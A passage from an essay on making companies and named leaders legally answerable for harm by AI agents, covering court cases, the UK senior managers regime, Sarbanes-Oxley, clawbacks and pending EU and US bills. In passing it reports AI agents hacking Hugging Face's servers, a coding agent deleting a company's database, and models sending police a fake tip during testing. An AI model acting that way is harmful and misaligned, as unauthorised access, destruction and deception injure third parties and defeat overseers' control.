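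Companies that publish accounts of such episodes give critics and plaintiffs evidence they would not otherwise have. LASST built much of its case on OpenAI's report. Company leaders who see this may publish less next time, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### Google's summaries in a German court

A medical association complained to the Regional Court in Frankfurt, Germany, that Google's AI-generated summary about a penis-lengthening operation was wrong. In September 2025 the court refused an injunction because it did not consider the summary false when read as a whole. But it accepted that false medical information in such a summary could, in principle, be an unlawful use of Google's market power.

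The court could assess the summary without asking what anyone at Google had known or intended. The decision offers little guidance on who would pay for a hacked server, because a published sentence is much easier to judge than 17,600 actions by 700 agents, and the law on market power applies only to dominant companies. It still contrasts usefully with the American hacking statute, because the judges treated the summary as Google's conduct and then considered whether it was harmful.

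### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, as LASST does. LASST is suing over one past attack, but the November plaintiffs are mainly concerned with a possible future catastrophe, so they will find it harder to prove that they have been injured and that the harm is likely enough to justify such a sweeping order.

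Their evidence includes public warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. A chief executive who has said this cannot easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. But a general warning does not identify a particular precaution that the company failed to take. If courts treated warnings as admissions, some leaders would probably stop giving them.

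## Rules that make named leaders answerable in advance and afterwards

Lawsuits over AI agents mostly name companies, so anyone who wants to question a particular leader must first find out who was in charge. Some rules establish who is in charge before anything goes wrong. Others make leaders sign statements, put their pay at risk, or require companies to keep evidence and hand it over. Several of these rules come from finance, where regulators have had much longer to see how they work.

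### Named persons

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how it works:

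1. A regulator approves each senior manager before they start.
2. A statement of responsibilities sets out what that person answers for.
3. The firm draws up a map of who manages what. It must give certain responsibilities, such as outsourcing, to a particular senior manager.
4. Each senior manager must take reasonable steps to carry out their responsibilities.

Suppose a bank's AI agents wrongly close 5,000 accounts overnight. The regulator can look up who was responsible for that area, then ask that person which test results they saw, which limits they approved and what they did about earlier errors. This solves much of the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. It works even if nobody was watching when the accounts closed.

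Under the original, harsher law, if a firm broke a rule, the responsible manager would have had to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government dropped this reversed burden of proof in October 2015, five months before the regime began. CMS's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) explains that the regulator must now show that the manager failed to take such steps. According to Venkata's *A change of heart* (2016), the commission had strongly recommended the reversed burden and both regulators had supported it.

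Simon Morris, a lawyer quoted by CMS, thought the reversal was never likely to make much difference in practice. That may be right for a bank with thorough records, but the reversal would probably matter more for fast systems, where records may be the only evidence. If nobody recorded why the bank deployed an agent or what the tests found, the regulator now has trouble proving its case. Under the dropped rule, the manager would have had that difficulty instead, and so would have had a strong reason to keep records.

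### The fine on TSB's technology chief

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems to a new computer platform over a weekend. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking all failed. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer at the time of the failure, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

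The authority's final notice concerns what Abarca did in the months before the migration, and does not accuse him of causing a technical fault. His statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the migration, and he was in charge of the relationship with SABIS, a sister company that built the platform and would run it. About two weeks before the move, SABIS said in a letter that it was confident the platform would be ready. The letter relied on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, some of which described work the suppliers expected to do rather than work they had done. Abarca vouched for the letter in one paragraph of a memo recommending that the move go ahead, but the board never received the letter. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers, and he had not made the bank formally reassess SABIS after several smaller releases ran into trouble.

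Many companies that use AI agents are in a similar position, because they buy an agent from a supplier that built it on another company's model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that users may not be able to learn about such a system's risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or may not know of a risk themselves, and some risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact. The paper concludes that rules based on human foresight and control may become increasingly unworkable.

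The TSB case suggests that such rules can still help. Abarca had to notice that the suppliers had given him promises when he needed test results, but he did not have to predict which part of the platform would fail. A leader can likewise notice when a vendor's safety claims are not backed by test results. But the reasonable steps test does not help with a risk that no sensible question would have revealed.

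### How much the regime has changed

About 95% of the firms the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed for its evaluation said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour, as did 94% of the senior managers. But they were answering their own regulator, and praising the regime could make them look responsible. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of about 1,500 firms. The authority could not tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after failures. The evaluation also did not compare British banks with similar ones outside the regime, so it is weak evidence that the regime prevents failures.

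Penalties have been rare. Macfarlanes, a law firm, reports that the Financial Conduct Authority had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. That is roughly one in 2,000, based on the Treasury's 2015 estimate that the extended regime would cover about 100,000 senior managers. In 2018 Jes Staley of Barclays became the first chief executive fined under the regime, for personally trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Abarca's case is closer to the problem of fast systems, but Macfarlanes points out that it too depended on assurances he gave personally. Abarca's fine did not settle whether senior managers are liable for the failings of the people below them.

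The regime may be effective even though it has led to few fines. The authority calls it "supervisory-led", and a supervisor who knows whom to call may get a problem fixed without punishing anyone. Outsiders cannot easily check how often this happens. British rules also forbid firms to insure anyone against the regulators' fines, so a small fine may be worse for a manager than a large American settlement that an insurer pays.

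The government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), HM Treasury plans to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, though these managers would have the same duties. It also plans to repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and leave the regulators to write their own. The first changes, which did not need new legislation, mostly took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). For fast systems, losing a clear written statement would matter more than losing prior approval, because investigators use the statement to identify whom to question.

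A statement of responsibilities can also miss agents that nobody in charge knows about. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that staff in most organisations already use unapproved agents, often without the directors' knowledge. It proposes a public registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person, and advises organisations to deal only with registered agents. The proposal is untested. A "legal person" can be a company, so the registry would also have to name a human if it is to help anyone question a leader.

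### Signed certificates

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes a company's chief executive and finance chief sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if it was wilful. No executive can check every transaction, so the signature is meant to make them build a system that does. (The market access rule for brokers uses the same idea.)

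Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

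Scrushy's signature proved that he was responsible for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. They would face the same difficulty with a certificate about an AI agent if the executive certified only that the agent was safe to the best of her knowledge. The certificate would be easier to enforce if she had to certify particular facts, such as that she had read the results of a test of the automatic stop on a given date.

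Research on Sarbanes-Oxley is mixed. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found in 2007 that share prices hardly reacted when chief executives first certified their accounts, which suggests that investors learned little from the certifications. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the Act companies manipulated their accounting estimates less, but more often changed business decisions to reach profit targets, for example by cutting research. The Act introduced many reforms at once, just after a wave of scandals, so the cause of this shift is hard to identify. Still, a company whose leaders certify one error rate might well let errors grow in areas the certificate does not cover.

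### Taking back pay

A clawback is a rule that lets a company or regulator recover pay an executive has already received. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC can recover a year's bonuses and share profits from a chief executive or finance chief if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if someone else committed the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million under this rule in 2011, although the SEC never accused him of taking part in the fraud.

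A broader rule has applied to companies listed on American stock exchanges since late 2023. When a company corrects its financial statements, it must recover any bonus from the previous three years that its executives would not have received on the correct figures. Nobody has to prove fault, and the company may not compensate the executives for the loss. This is close to strict liability for leaders, though limited to money they should not have received.

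A rule triggered only by inaccurate accounts is too narrow for most harm by AI agents. If agents leak a hospital's records, the hospital's accounts may still be accurate. British banking rules introduced in 2015 are a better model because they also allowed banks to recover bonuses after serious failures of risk management, for at least seven years. Company boards can also take back pay. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of its chief executive's pay after employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, but it acted only after a public scandal.

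The main attraction of clawbacks for rare disasters is that they hold leaders answerable for longer. In the earlier example of a 1% yearly risk, a chief executive who stayed for five years had only a 5% chance of being in office when the catastrophe happened. If the company could recover her pay for ten years after she left, the chance that it happened while she still had something to lose would be 14%. If it happened after she left, an investigator would have to separate her decisions from her successors', which would be difficult without records.

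People seem to adjust to clawbacks, too. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2015 that companies that voluntarily adopted them manipulated their accounts less but their real business decisions more, as other companies had after Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Records and incident reports

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law. These duties fall on companies, so a chief executive may sign the report without being personally answerable for it.

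Such reports come too late to stop a fast system. One taking 1,000 actions a second would complete about 260 million in 72 hours and 1.3 billion in 15 days. The reports can still warn other companies and give a forum something to ask about, but that depends on what counts as an incident. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A definition that covered any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would have been clearer.

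Federal officials have asked for more without passing a law. On 9 October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the task force as writing that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand. A few days earlier, AI executives had signed a White House accord on controls and audits that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Unlike a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, the accord carries no penalty for the named leaders who signed it.

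Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including the model itself, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require security testing but make incident reports voluntary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Another Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026). Depending on its final wording, the draft could remove the state reporting duties before anyone knows how well they work.

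Companies have a reason to stay quiet, since a report can become evidence against them. One answer, described by Haykel, is to grant companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose what they find. Immunity might well produce more candid reports, but victims would lose their claims, and leaders would be explaining themselves to people who could no longer do much in response. A narrower version could keep only the report out of evidence and let victims prove the same facts in other ways.

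A company that falsely reassures the public about safety risks being sued. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the state accuses the company of knowingly testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. If the claim about misleading the public succeeds, companies that must publish safety policies will have more reason to follow them.

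### A duty to have a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, reject the system's output and stop it. Other articles require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. Developers and deployers must both keep automatically generated logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

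The article requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, so a person need not approve every action. A developer could comply partly by setting limits in advance. However, a company might hire an overseer who satisfies the law on paper but cannot keep up with the machine. The legal scholar Melanie Fink warns that the overseer may then become a "liability sponge", much like Elish's moral crumple zone. The experiments on automation bias support her concern. The Act's fines fall on the organisation, but an employer or a prosecutor may still look first at the person who was supposed to intervene.

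The duty also depends on what an agent is for, which is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but generally not one that writes code and puts it into operation. Article 14 would therefore probably not have applied to the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. Refusing to allow such a system is at least consistent, because its deployer could not explain afterwards how its behaviour had changed.

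### Liability after the event in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. An injured person can therefore win without reconstructing what an agent did second by second.

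The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but only for individuals. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it, and neither could a customer whose only harm was financial loss from an agent wrongly cancelling a policy. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with some of these cases by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own law.

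### American bills

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over AI products. Developers would be liable for careless design or missing warnings, and strictly liable for defective, unreasonably dangerous products. "Design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that nobody designed what the agent did. As in Europe, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident. Developers could not unreasonably limit their liability by contract, which might end the caps that now leave customers with most of the risk.

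The bill covers financial loss, and its headings refer to harm to "business or consumer", but its list of who can sue includes individuals and attorneys general and not companies. It defines a developer as any "person", including an individual, who designs, codes, produces or owns the system. Read literally, this might include the programmer who wrote the code but not the chief executive who ordered the system's release. Courts might read the definition more sensibly, but the bill has no provision that makes officers answerable for their company's products.

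After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call, it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. Stanciuc describes the developers' duty as putting reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A recklessness standard would not require proof that OpenAI's staff knew which computers the agents were entering, but it would still require evidence that someone saw a serious risk and took it anyway.

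Other proposals would require less proof. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties harmed by an AI agent to sue its developer. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. These bills follow the economic argument for strict liability and share its weakness when the developer cannot pay.

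The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill on product liability in addition to its one on catastrophic harm. The bill rules out "acted on its own" as a defence, treats the developer as the manufacturer, and voids contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. It holds the companies behind an AI model responsible but does not specify which person inside a company must explain what happened.

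The table sorts the main rules and proposals by whom they reach.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | In force, with changes under way | Named individuals in financial firms |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | In force | Chief executive and finance chief |
| US clawback rule | In force | Pay of executive officers |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | California in force, New York from January 2027 | Companies |
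| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 for most high-risk uses | In practice, companies and public bodies |
| EU Product Liability Directive | From 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers and importers, almost always companies |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Developers and deployers, with no rule for officers |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | AI companies and users, who may be individuals |
| CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act | Drafts | Developers |
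| Future of Life Institute product liability bill | Model text | Companies |

Nearly all the rules that hold leaders personally accountable were written for finance, while AI rules mostly hold only the company accountable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Under the current proposals, the liable creators would almost always be corporations.

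### Should leaders be personally liable?

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a hair growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, thinks company leaders should be personally accountable for AI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he argues that company fines are just another business expense, while leaders stand to make billions and risk nothing personally.

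One successful founder says that, in his experience, personal exposure makes a leader worry about dangers that no checklist mentions and ensures that bad news reaches the top. His account covers only his own company, so it is weak evidence of what liability would do elsewhere. But he is asking for a rule that could hurt his own investments, so his view is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

Tsetis would punish only leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. Most people would accept that rule, but it would let off executives who never ask about problems. A test of whether leaders took reasonable steps therefore seems better suited to fast systems.

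Naming a responsible leader can make that person a scapegoat. Abarca was the only TSB executive whom the regulators publicly fined, yet he was hardly the only person responsible for the bank announcing a new timetable almost a month before it finished the planning behind it. Naming people in advance reduces this danger if they have real authority, because the organisation cannot then pick somebody convenient to blame afterwards. But colleagues can still avoid blame by pointing to the named person.

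Personal liability might also make leaders too cautious, as the threat of prison can. The Prudential Regulation Authority heard a related concern that firms might avoid risk by appointing managers who resembled their predecessors. Judging leaders by the steps they took rather than the outcome should limit this caution.

The threat that talented people will leave is harder to assess. City AM's *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* reports fears that the reversed burden of proof would scare the best bankers away from London. The government dropped that rule, so the fear was never tested. The milder regime did take effect, and the authority says the initial nervousness has faded, though its survey could not include people who had turned down a job because of the regime. AI companies might lose some executives to places with softer rules, including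 those least willing to answer for their decisions, whose departure would matter less.

 

Hindsight is probably the most serious problem. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for precautions against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged the decision without knowing the outcome said yes, compared with more than half of those who knew the flood had happened. A regulator looking back at an AI disaster will probably make the same mistake. The best protection is a dated record of what the leader knew and why she went ahead, so careful leaders have their own reason to want one.

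### Leaders and companies abroad

A rule has little effect if the person it names, or the company's money, is in another country. The AI LEAD Act would require each foreign developer, before offering its system in the United States, to appoint an agent there who accepts court papers. The Attorney General would keep a public list of these agents. A developer that did not appoint an agent could not deploy its system in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the ban.

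A registered agent solves only the problem of how to start a lawsuit. The agent does not have to hold any of the developer's money or know how the developer's system works. If the developer ignores a judgment against it, the claimant must find its assets in the United States or ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and no general treaty obliges foreign courts to enforce American judgments. A ban is also hard to apply to a model that anyone can download.

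The bill would let victims sue the deployer in place of a developer who is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give companies a reason to check whom they buy from, but a small American firm could end up paying for a foreign developer's defect that it had no means of finding. The EU's Product Liability Directive similarly makes the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative liable when the manufacturer is based outside the EU.

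Fines can fall far short, as they have with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from photographs online. Data protection authorities in several EU countries have together fined it more than €90 million, but Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that EU law does not apply to it. When the Dutch authority added a fine of €30.5 million in 2024, it said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. Directors travel and may own property abroad, so they can be easier to reach than a company with no offices abroad. Their own country may still refuse to help, particularly if its government regards the company as a national asset.
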